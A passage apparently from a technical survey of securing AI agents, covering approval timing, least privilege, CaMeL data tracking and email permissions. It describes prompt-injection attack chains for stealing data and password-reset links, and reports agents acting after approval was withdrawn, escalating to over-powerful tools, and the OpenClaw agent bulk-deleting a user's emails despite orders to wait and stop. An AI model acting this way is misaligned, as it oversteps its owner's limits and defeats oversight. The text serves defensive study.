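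On ASB, the remaining attacks mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, or one that changes only what the agent tells the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver would detect the loosening, but that helps only if the approver refuses the change.

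### Permission when an action takes effect

An approval can become invalid before the agent uses it. Suppose that at 14:00 the owner approves deployment of the two-line fix, and the assistant then spends ten minutes running tests. At 14:05 the owner hears of another problem and withdraws the approval. If the deployment service checks only that the code matches the approved version, it will still deploy the fix at 14:10.

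*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval flaws that the vendors of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In five of them, an approval outlasted a change that should have cancelled it. For example, OpenClaw would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. In one case, a Claude Code user approved a plugin at a fixed version, but the product used the latest code from a branch with the same name.

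Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change should check authority at that moment, which he calls commit-time authorisation. It should confirm that:

- the approval is still in force and covers this exact change
- the facts it relied on are still true
- any steps that had to come first are finished
- the request matches the approved target, operation and content
- nobody has cancelled the work it belongs to

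A single approval has to meet all the conditions that apply. Suppose approval 3 was given for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and approval 4 is given for that version but later withdrawn. A careless program might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current version. Approval 3 would pass the first check and approval 4 the second, even though nobody currently approves a change to version 8.

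The service also has to check authority and make the change in one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse between the two. If a separate service manages approvals, it can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change. Withdrawing the original approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice on their own that their authority had changed. The agents had instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority when the service did not check for it.

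| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests. The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed it, but Sonnet still completed nine of them without authority and GPT completed eight. The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT regularly checked without one.

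Services with the commit-time check made no unauthorised changes, as their design guarantees, and the check added less than a millisecond on average. Agents could also keep working after a refusal. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish to a live system after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. The service refused, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents instead published to a test system, the fallback given in their instructions.

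An owner can't add this check to someone else's mail or cloud service. A broker could shorten the gap between the check and the change by checking the approval just before it forwards a request, but the provider would still make the change in a separate, later step. The check also doesn't cover changes that reach the service by another route.

### When agents choose the stronger tool

An agent may also have several permitted ways to do a task and choose one with more power than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, the test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cited. Each simulated scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. Three of the tools do this through the normal personnel system, and the other three use much broader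 powers, such as writing directly to the employee database.

The first call to each of the three ordinary tools returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a failure if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in fewer than 10% of scenarios.

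Repeated errors made some models much more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool as its first action in five scenarios. It turned to one in 13 more scenarios after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The events at PocketOS followed a similar course. The benchmark makes every ordinary tool fail at first, so its rates are a poor guide to how often agents escalate in daily use.

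### Elastic least privilege

Yang and colleagues' agents held all six tools from the start. Parkinson and colleagues instead propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent normally holds very little authority and borrows more, at a price, when it needs it. A credential issuer outside the model enforces the limits, and the agent can see the price of each choice. Their example is a coding agent whose owner has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones.

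| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always holds | Read reported issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy | Read and write code in all 50 repositories, and open pull requests |
| Ceiling | What it may never hold | Deletion, administrative changes and certain combinations of access |
| Lease | The longest it can borrow a permission | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
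| Budget | What it can spend on borrowed permissions | 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The agent pays for each minute it holds a borrowed permission, whether or not it uses it:

```
cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over the permissions it has borrowed)
```

w is the power of a permission, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. The factor h starts at 1, rises when the agent makes repeated requests, and falls over time.

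In the example, the owner asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent gets temporary read access and finds the fault in six minutes. It then gets temporary write access, makes the repair and gives up both permissions after another six minutes. The value of s starts at 1.5 because strangers can write in the public issues the agent reads, and it rises to 3 when the agent can also publish code.

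| Minutes | Permissions borrowed | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 6–12 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The repair uses 93 units. An agent that borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for the full 20 minutes would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in all. Most of the difference comes from giving the permissions up early, since the second agent would have used 144 units if it had also stopped after 12 minutes.

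Parkinson and colleagues chose these settings to illustrate the idea, and the figures come from a short simulation in which no real agent repaired a build. The example therefore doesn't show that a model would borrow permissions so sparingly.

The issuer enforces its limits whether or not the model cooperates. It withdraws a permission when the lease expires, and withdraws everything above the baseline if the budget runs out. In a simulated attack, a hijacked agent borrowed read access to one private repository after another. Each request used more of the budget than the last, and the budget covered eight. The agent held each permission for between 11 and 18 minutes before the budget ran out, which was long enough to copy the code. The ceiling, not the budget, stopped it from publishing what it had read.

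A budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but the agent can still do harm within those limits. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Their guarantees hold only if every route to the accounts goes through the issuer, so an old token in a file would defeat them. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

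In October 2026, the same group partly tested whether agents respond to visible costs. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the ToolPrivBench scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The agents had no budget, so they could ignore the notes.

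The largest effect was on Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate of premature escalation fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Notes about response times, added as a control, didn't lower the rate for any model. Most of Qwen's improvement was only a delay. The model tried all three ordinary tools once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool anyway, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The share of scenarios it completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 21.5%.

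Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege, and to retry at the same level after an error, raised that figure to 51.1%. Even so, five of the eight models safely completed fewer than a third of scenarios with the best combination of notes and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it usually stopped after the errors and reported them, and it finished only 19.9% of tasks without help. The notes are easy to add and worth having, but they can't replace enforced limits.

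### Why browsers are harder to control

Rules such as Progent's depend on tools with clear names and arguments, but a browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, which don't identify the resulting action. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't yet handle agents that work through graphical interfaces. They suggest a future version could limit clicks to a certain region of the screen, but that would not control what the buttons there do.

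The page may also change between the agent's decision and its click. In Santos-Grueiro's design for browsers, an approval covers a specific operation, with its content, on a particular element in a particular version of the page. If the page has since reloaded with a different item in that place, the approval no longer applies. For this to work, the browser must keep track of elements and page versions, and the website must check them when it makes the change.

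Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the web requests the browser sends when the agent acts on a page. In the earlier task of commenting on a GitLab issue, a rule can allow the request that posts the comment and block requests that change anything else. The rule works whether the agent clicks a button or presses a key, because the website receives the same kind of request.

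A request's effect isn't always obvious from its address and contents, so ceLLMate relies on website developers to describe what their requests do. If the assistant used a cloud provider's website to repair the failed export, clicking "Save" on the export job's page would send a different request from clicking "Save" on the page for new users. ceLLMate could allow the first and block the second, but only if the provider had described both. Predicting the right rules from a user's sentence is still an open problem.

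## Limits on combining private data, untrusted text and outbound channels

A program that checks each action separately can approve every step of a theft. In the failed export, an agent that follows a hidden request to paste the logs into the reply takes only steps the owner has allowed. The harm comes from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out.

### The lethal trifecta

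Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to content that an attacker may control, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data to the attacker. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into handing over the data, and that removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

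People often give an agent private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel without noticing the combination. A user may connect an agent to a document store, a web search tool and a chat service, each from a different company, and none of those companies can see all the connections. Some tools, such as a mailbox, supply all three elements on their own.

Willison considers the outbound channel the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model and distorting its answers. OpenAI's security chief said the mode gives up some functions and suits people at higher risk, not everyone.

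### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a design rule. Its name comes partly from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) describes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that guideline, code may combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

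| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| Output | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | Can change state or communicate externally |
| What it requires | Avoid combining all three | At most two in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent |

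Meta says an email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, running in a test environment with no real data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The two rules differ most on changes of state, such as deleting a file or altering a setting. For example, an assistant might read customers' emails and be able to delete a production database, but have no way to send data out. It doesn't have the trifecta, because an attacker couldn't receive any data. Under Meta's rule it has all three properties and needs supervision, since the database is a sensitive system and deleting it changes state.

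Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this extension but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any system that matters to the user's security counts as sensitive, so an agent without access to sensitive systems can make only minor changes. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition resolves the objection, but it requires whoever applies the rule to recognise every system where a change could do serious harm.

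Neither rule covers an agent's own mistakes. Meta's rule allows a coding agent to change production systems if the agent reads only material from trusted authors. Such an agent could still repeat the deletion at PocketOS, where nobody has reported any hostile text. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege.

Whether agents still need such rules depends on how well models and filters resist prompt injection. Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adjusting their attacks as they went, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

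Anthropic published much better results in August 2026. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that a company Anthropic commissioned tried 72 attack scenarios on Claude Code's auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models. The result is encouraging, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He suggests an attack the test may not have covered, in which the setup instructions for a software package tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. If such an attack worked, limits on combining private data, untrusted text and outbound channels would still help.

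### Labels that outlast a permission

Parkinson and colleagues build the Rule of Two into the credential issuer of their elastic scheme. Each permission carries labels for what it exposes the agent to or allows it to do. Reading public issues is "untrusted", reading private code is "private", and writing to a public repository is "outbound". The issuer keeps a list of every label the session has acquired and applies one test to each request:

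```
new labels = labels so far ∪ labels of the requested permission
refuse if new labels contain {untrusted, private, outbound}
```

A label stays on the session after the agent gives up the permission, because whatever the agent read is still in the model's context. The session ends only when the software discards that context. The issuer starts a session when the owner sets a task, so the agent can't clear its labels by asking for a new session. Sub-agents inherit the session's labels.

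The simulated attack from the previous section shows why the labels have to last. In it, an agent summarising issues in a public repository reads one that contains an instruction to collect the agent owner's private code and publish it.

| Minute | Agent's request | Labels on the session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Read public issues | Untrusted | Allowed |
| 92–99 | Read eight private repositories, one a minute | Untrusted, private | Allowed, at a rising price |
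| 96 | Open a public pull request | Untrusted, private | The ceiling blocks it |
| 100 | Read a ninth private repository | Untrusted, private | The budget is too low |
| 110 | None | Untrusted, private | The budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight |
| 125 | Open a public pull request | Untrusted, private | The ceiling blocks it again |

By minute 125, the agent could no longer open any private repository. An issuer that checked only current permissions would have approved its request to write in public, because the Rule of Two allows an agent to read public issues and write publicly. The agent could then have published the private code it had already read. The ceiling blocked the request because the session still had the "private" label, and would have done so regardless of the remaining budget.

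These labels sometimes block more than necessary. Meta describes an agent that does research on the open web, then permanently loses its outbound access before it opens internal systems. This order protects against data theft because the agent has no private data to send while it is online. Parkinson and colleagues' issuer would still deny the agent internal access, because the "outbound" label also persists after outbound access ends.

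Session labels are also coarse. Once the assistant has read the customer's email and the private logs, it can't even send "Your export is working again", although that sentence contains nothing from the logs. To allow the harmless message and block the harmful one, a system has to track where each piece of data came from.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this by separating planning from reading. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the system builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request but never receives the content of emails or files. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

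The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the reply about the failed export, it might write:

```
thread  = read_thread("export failing")
address = quarantined_model("find the customer's address", thread)
send_email(to=address, body="Your export is working again.")
```

CaMeL runs the program line by line in its own interpreter. It stores the email's text in the variable `thread`, and the privileged model never reads that text. If the email contains an instruction to delete a database, CaMeL doesn't carry it out, because the program has no line that deletes databases and the quarantined model can't add one.

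The email can still affect the quarantined model's answers. Hidden text might cause the model to return an attacker's address, a weakness in Willison's original design. CaMeL addresses this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter passes these tags, called capabilities, on to anything it computes from the value. Here `address` inherits the untrusted source of `thread`. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one that allows only known recipients, and can ask the owner about any other address.

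The same tags protect private data. If the program put part of the logs into the message, that text would keep the logs' list of permitted readers. The interpreter could then stop the message from reaching the customer, while still allowing the plain sentence that session labels would block.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, one of the two collections of simulated tasks used to test Progent. Later tests by other groups support the security claim but show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack and 195 of 629 when under attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and 356 respectively.

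*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped 99.3% of attacks on tasks from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, with a utility score of 31.0%. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 seconds for Agent-Sentry. This comparison and SecureClaw's both come from developers of competing systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code for its test, so the exact completion rates should be read with some caution.

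In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain much of the loss in performance. The privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs a full description of the format each tool returns. They added these descriptions before testing, but most failures still occurred because the plan was fixed too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, while CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

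The failed export is a hard case because the assistant must read the logs to learn which repository needs the change. The privileged model could write a program that calls the quarantined model to choose the repository and write the fix. But the logs contain product names that customers typed, so the fix would be tagged as untrusted. The owner would have to review it or set a policy that allows code derived from untrusted text into the repository.

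Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion less with stronger models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent in a group with CaMeL does not necessarily protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent fetched the records from a database, and another could send chat messages and emails. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

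The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans because their planning models never received the records. The coordinator then put the summary into its instructions for the messaging agent, which treated all of that text as a trusted request from its user. The messaging agent's planning model added a line that emailed the data out.

Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and a separate one for data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. Data keeps its tags when it passes from one agent to the next.

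The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested each model and design on 949 tasks that included an attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
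| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents went through an instruction from one agent to another. In the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so this test can't show how much protection CaMeL adds for such a model. Hostile text couldn't add steps to a plan in the tests, but because the researchers ran them all without data policies, the results don't show how well the tags stop private data from reaching the wrong person through a permitted step.

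### Answering a stranger from private records

Some legitimate jobs need all three of the capabilities that these limits forbid combining. Suppose someone emails the software company from an unfamiliar address, says she works for one of its customers, and asks for a copy of last month's invoice. To answer, the assistant must read a stranger's email, open private records and send a message.

Session labels would block the reply once the assistant had read the email and the invoice. CaMeL could handle part of the task if the owner set a policy that an invoice may go only to the address in that customer's record. The quarantined model would extract the customer's name from the email, and the program would look up the invoice and send it to the recorded address. If the sender lied about which customer she worked for, the invoice would still go to the customer it belonged to, causing a nuisance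 without leaking data.

However, the writer would receive nothing at her own address unless the customer's record listed it. If she were a new customer and only the company's private engineering notes contained the answer to her question, someone would have to decide whether she may have that information, because no record would show it.

The simplest solution is for the owner to approve the reply. This keeps the assistant flexible and takes little time for a few emails a day. With hundreds a day, the owner would probably start approving by habit, as most of the testers in Anthropic's August study apparently did. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the approval request from facts the issuer holds rather than from the agent's explanation. They also group requests. In their simulation, the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a job meant to summarise public issues,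 which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

A sanitised hand-off avoids asking the owner each time. One session reads the email and fills in a form with a customer number and a request type from a short list. An ordinary program checks the form and passes it to a second session, which can open the records and reply but never sees the email. Someone has to design and maintain the form, and it loses anything that doesn't fit, such as a complaint that the invoice shows the wrong tax rate. A free-text summary written by a model would preserve more, but a hostile instruction could survive in it, as happened in the job applicant test, where the summary carried the attack to the next agent.

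A new session avoids the problem if the owner reads the email and types "send Mrs Lee her March invoice" into it. The new session must not have access to the mailbox, where it could read the same email, or to memories and files from the old session, which could contain the stranger's text. With this approach, the owner does part of the assistant's work and can still be deceived about who Mrs Lee is.

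### When a label is wrong

Each of these controls depends on somebody describing tools and data correctly. If the issuer wrongly lists a tool as having no outbound channel, the ceiling allows the forbidden combination without raising an alarm.

According to Willison, Anthropic left an outbound channel open in Claude's web-reading tool. The tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also followed links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's log then contained the user's name, home city and employer. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

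Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. These emails could leak private data even though they stayed in the user's inbox, because they could include an image stored on an attacker's server, and opening the message sent that server a request that could contain the data. A destination correctly labeled as safe can also become unsafe later. Salesforce allowed its agent to load images from a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers were able to register the domain themselves.

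Labels on senders and records are also hard to apply correctly. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, which should keep its "untrusted" label. The owner may mark the customer database as private but forget that the export job's logs contain extracts from it.

CaMeL computes many of its tags automatically, but someone still has to write the policies and describe where each tool's data comes from. Its interpreter can also leave a trusted tag on a value that depends on untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified this gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues say multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the value can keep its trusted tag even though it depends on the email's contents.

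Parkinson and colleagues propose having a language model suggest labels from a tool's description and code, then checking them with conventional software. That software could find a network connection missing from the description, but not whether a customer would mind who reads her invoice.

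## Email accounts

To resolve the failed export, the assistant has to read one customer's emailed complaint and, once the export works, send her one reply. The mailbox part of N therefore contains two permissions, one to read that thread and one to send a single message to that customer. Neither Gmail nor Microsoft offers a credential that narrow.

### What the mail permissions cover

Google publishes the scopes that a program can request for Gmail. Microsoft publishes a similar list for Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Outlook and Exchange mailboxes. The table matches the main scopes in the two lists.

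| What the agent can do | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and subjects, but not the text of messages | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
| Read every message | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Send to anyone | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Write drafts | gmail.compose, which also sends | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Read, change and delete messages | gmail.modify, which also sends | Mail.ReadWrite, which does not send |
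| Change settings | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |

None of these permissions can be limited to a sender, a thread, a label or a recipient. If the owner has received 20 messages a day for ten years, gmail.readonly gives an assistant access to about 73,000 messages when it needs perhaps three. Microsoft Graph allows an organisation to grant a program narrower access to some other kinds of data, such as selected SharePoint lists, but no mail permission has a "selected" version.

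An owner might want the assistant to draft replies and leave them for a person to send. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission allows this, but it also lets the assistant delete the mailbox's contents. Gmail has no scope for drafts alone, because gmail.compose also allows sending. Gmail is safer for deletion, since gmail.modify lets a program move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. Permanent deletion requires a broader scope, which Google tells developers to request only if they need it.

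Gmail also has scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside the mail window. These scopes work only while the owner is using the add-on, and their names refer to the current message. They are the closest Gmail comes to granting access to a single email, but they don't suit an assistant that works while the owner is away.

Microsoft's delegated permissions cover the mailbox of the person who signed in, while its application permissions work without anyone signed in and cover every mailbox in the organisation. When it introduced a way to narrow application permissions, Microsoft (2022) called the existing ones "coarse-grained" and acknowledged that they led to over-privileged programs. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains the newer method, in which an administrator grants a permission such as Mail.Read for chosen mailboxes, though the program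 can still read everything in them.

An administrator can easily cancel this limit by accident. Microsoft adds the new permissions to those the program already has through Entra, its general identity system. If the administrator forgets to remove an old, unrestricted Mail.Read grant, the program can still read every mailbox. Microsoft's test command ignores grants made in Entra, so it can show a mailbox as out of scope even while the agent is reading it. Changes can also take up to two hours to affect a busy program, so this is a poor way to stop an agent that is making a mistake.

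### How reading mail can open other accounts

Google puts gmail.readonly in its most tightly controlled class of scopes and gmail.send one class lower. Reading someone's mail can be enough to take over their other accounts, even if the program can't alter anything in the mailbox.

Suppose hidden text in a customer's email has led the assistant to follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker enters the owner's address on the code host's login page and claims to have forgotten the password. The code host emails the owner a reset link. The assistant finds the message and passes the link to the attacker, who chooses a new password and logs in. The assistant needed no permission at the code host. Some services shorten the process by emailing a "magic link" that logs in whoever opens it.

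For the attack to work, the assistant must be able to pass the link on, such as in a reply or a web request, or open it itself. It can open the link if the sandbox's network rules allow access to the code host, which the failed export requires. A second login check, such as a code from a phone app, stops many of these attacks if the service still asks for it after a password reset. Limiting the assistant to senders and subjects would hide the links, but some services put login codes in the subject line.

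An agent could do something similar without an attacker. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, written by the security vendor Material, describes an agent that finds a password in an email thread and uses it to finish a task. Material's product hides reset links until the reader passes another identity check. This would interrupt the attack above, but the product has to recognise reset messages from every service the owner uses.

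Besides receiving password resets, a business mailbox may hold years of contracts, invoices and personal letters, and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that can both read the mailbox and send email therefore needs supervision.

### The Vercel breach

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach that began with an AI tool. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker compromised Context.ai, a tool that one of its employees used. The attacker then:

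1. took over the employee's Google Workspace account, which belonged to Vercel
2. used it to get into the employee's Vercel account
3. moved from there into Vercel's internal systems
4. decrypted settings that customers had stored with Vercel

Those settings, called environment variables, often contain passwords and keys for databases and other services. Vercel has a "sensitive" option that prevents anyone from reading a value back, and the attacker obtained values that customers had stored without it. Vercel told customers to replace any keys among those values, and warned that deleting a project would not make a stolen key harmless.

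According to a Context.ai statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the attacker appears to have begun by using a stolen OAuth token to access Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai also said that Vercel was not its customer. One employee's use of the tool was enough to expose the company. Vercel describes the theft as part of a broader compromise of Context.ai's Google connection, potentially affecting hundreds of users at many organisations.

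Vercel does not say what permissions the employee had granted, whether the attacker read any mail, or how the attacker went from access through a token to control of the whole account. Material's article uses the breach as an example of attackers moving from a mailbox to other services through stored passwords, password resets and magic links, which is plausible but goes beyond what Vercel has confirmed. There is better evidence that access granted to an AI tool can give an attacker a first step into systems unrelated to the tool's work.

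If Context.ai's account is right, the attacker used the token directly, without tricking an agent, so neither a sandbox around the agent's code nor an approval prompt before each action would have stopped the attack. As at Composio, the weak point was the company that stored the tokens. A narrower grant would have given the attacker less initial access. Administrators can also prevent employees from connecting such tools on their own. Microsoft lists the delegated mail permissions as not requiring an administrator's consent, so unless a company sets a stricter rule, employees can give an outside service access to their whole mailbox.

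### The OpenClaw deletion

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails from the personal inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, with no attacker involved. She was running OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Kirk and Daly tested, on a Mac mini. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to."

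The agent began deleting anyway. In screenshots that Futurism reproduces, it proposed to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. Yue told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. She ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes. The agent later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails".

Yue had used the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox. She believes her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Her instruction to wait was lost in that compression. She was less sure why the agent then acted so boldly. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files,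 but thought she might have missed one.

Many outlets covered the incident, including Krebs on Security (2026), but their reports rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm one another. The basic facts seem reliable, since Yue was a direct witness with no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Compaction is her diagnosis of the cause, and the figure of "hundreds" comes from the agent. Some retellings made larger claims. For example, Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes an academic who told a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

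Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require permission to read. If the agent had held a read-only token, the mail service would have refused to delete anything, even if the agent forgot her instruction. To prevent a repeat, the agent saved a rule in its memory file requiring approval before any bulk action. The rule may help, since the agent can reload it in later sessions, but it is still text that the model may fail to follow.

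### Applying the other designs

A container would not have protected Yue's messages, because they were on the mail provider's servers. A sandbox can still help by blocking connections to sites where a password-reset link would work, but work on the failed export requires access to two of the most valuable of those sites, the code host and the cloud provider.

A read-only scope would have prevented the deletion, but it would still have left every message open to the agent. It suits jobs such as finding a document or suggesting what to archive, if the agent has no easy way to send data out. An agent with only this scope can't complete the failed export, because that requires sending a reply.

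A broker would protect the mail token, but if its rules allow any request to Gmail, it will pass along a request to trash a thousand messages. An owner can write stricter rules, such as "send only to this customer", but the broker then has to parse email. A program can give Gmail an outgoing message as one encoded block, so the broker must decode it and check every recipient, including those in Cc and Bcc. It also has to check attachments, because a message sent only to that customer can still include a file the customer shouldn't see.

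Asking the owner for approval works well when an agent drafts a reply, because the owner knows what the message should say and can check the address and a few lines of text in ten seconds. Sorting a large inbox this way is much harder, since approving decisions on 3,000 messages at five seconds each would take more than four hours. If the agent asked once for the whole batch, the owner couldn't tell what they were approving.

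Bulk work is safer when mistakes can be reversed. The agent can propose groups, such as newsletters from one sender, and a program outside the model can archive them in small batches and keep a list so the change can be undone. Gmail's trash also gives some protection if the owner notices in time, but it doesn't help with messages the agent has already sent.

#### A separate mailbox or a filter

The owner can also limit what the assistant can read by giving it its own mailbox and forwarding it the complaint. A mistake or theft then exposes only what people have sent there. The address should not be the login or recovery address for any account, so that it receives no usable password reset links. In a Microsoft organisation, an administrator can use the mailbox limit described above to confine the assistant to this mailbox. The delegated permission for shared mail is less suitable because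 it also covers the user's own mailbox.

A filter removes the need to forward messages. It is an ordinary program outside the sandbox that holds a read token for the owner's mailbox and passes only selected messages to the agent. The safest rule is to pass on only the one thread the owner has chosen. Passing on everything except password resets and confidential letters is more convenient, but any that the filter doesn't recognise will reach the agent. Choosing messages by sender is also risky unless the filter checks that the address is genuine, because senders can forge it. The filter's token gives read access to the whole mailbox, so the owner has to protect the filter as carefully as a broker.

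Both designs make the assistant less useful. Suppose the customer sent a second email under a different subject, naming the product that made the export crash. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox might find that email in seconds and go straight to the apostrophe. An assistant limited to one thread would have to find the cause in the logs or ask the owner. It also couldn't tell whether other customers had reported the same fault, or whether a colleague had already promised this customer a refund.

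### A narrow set-up for the failed export

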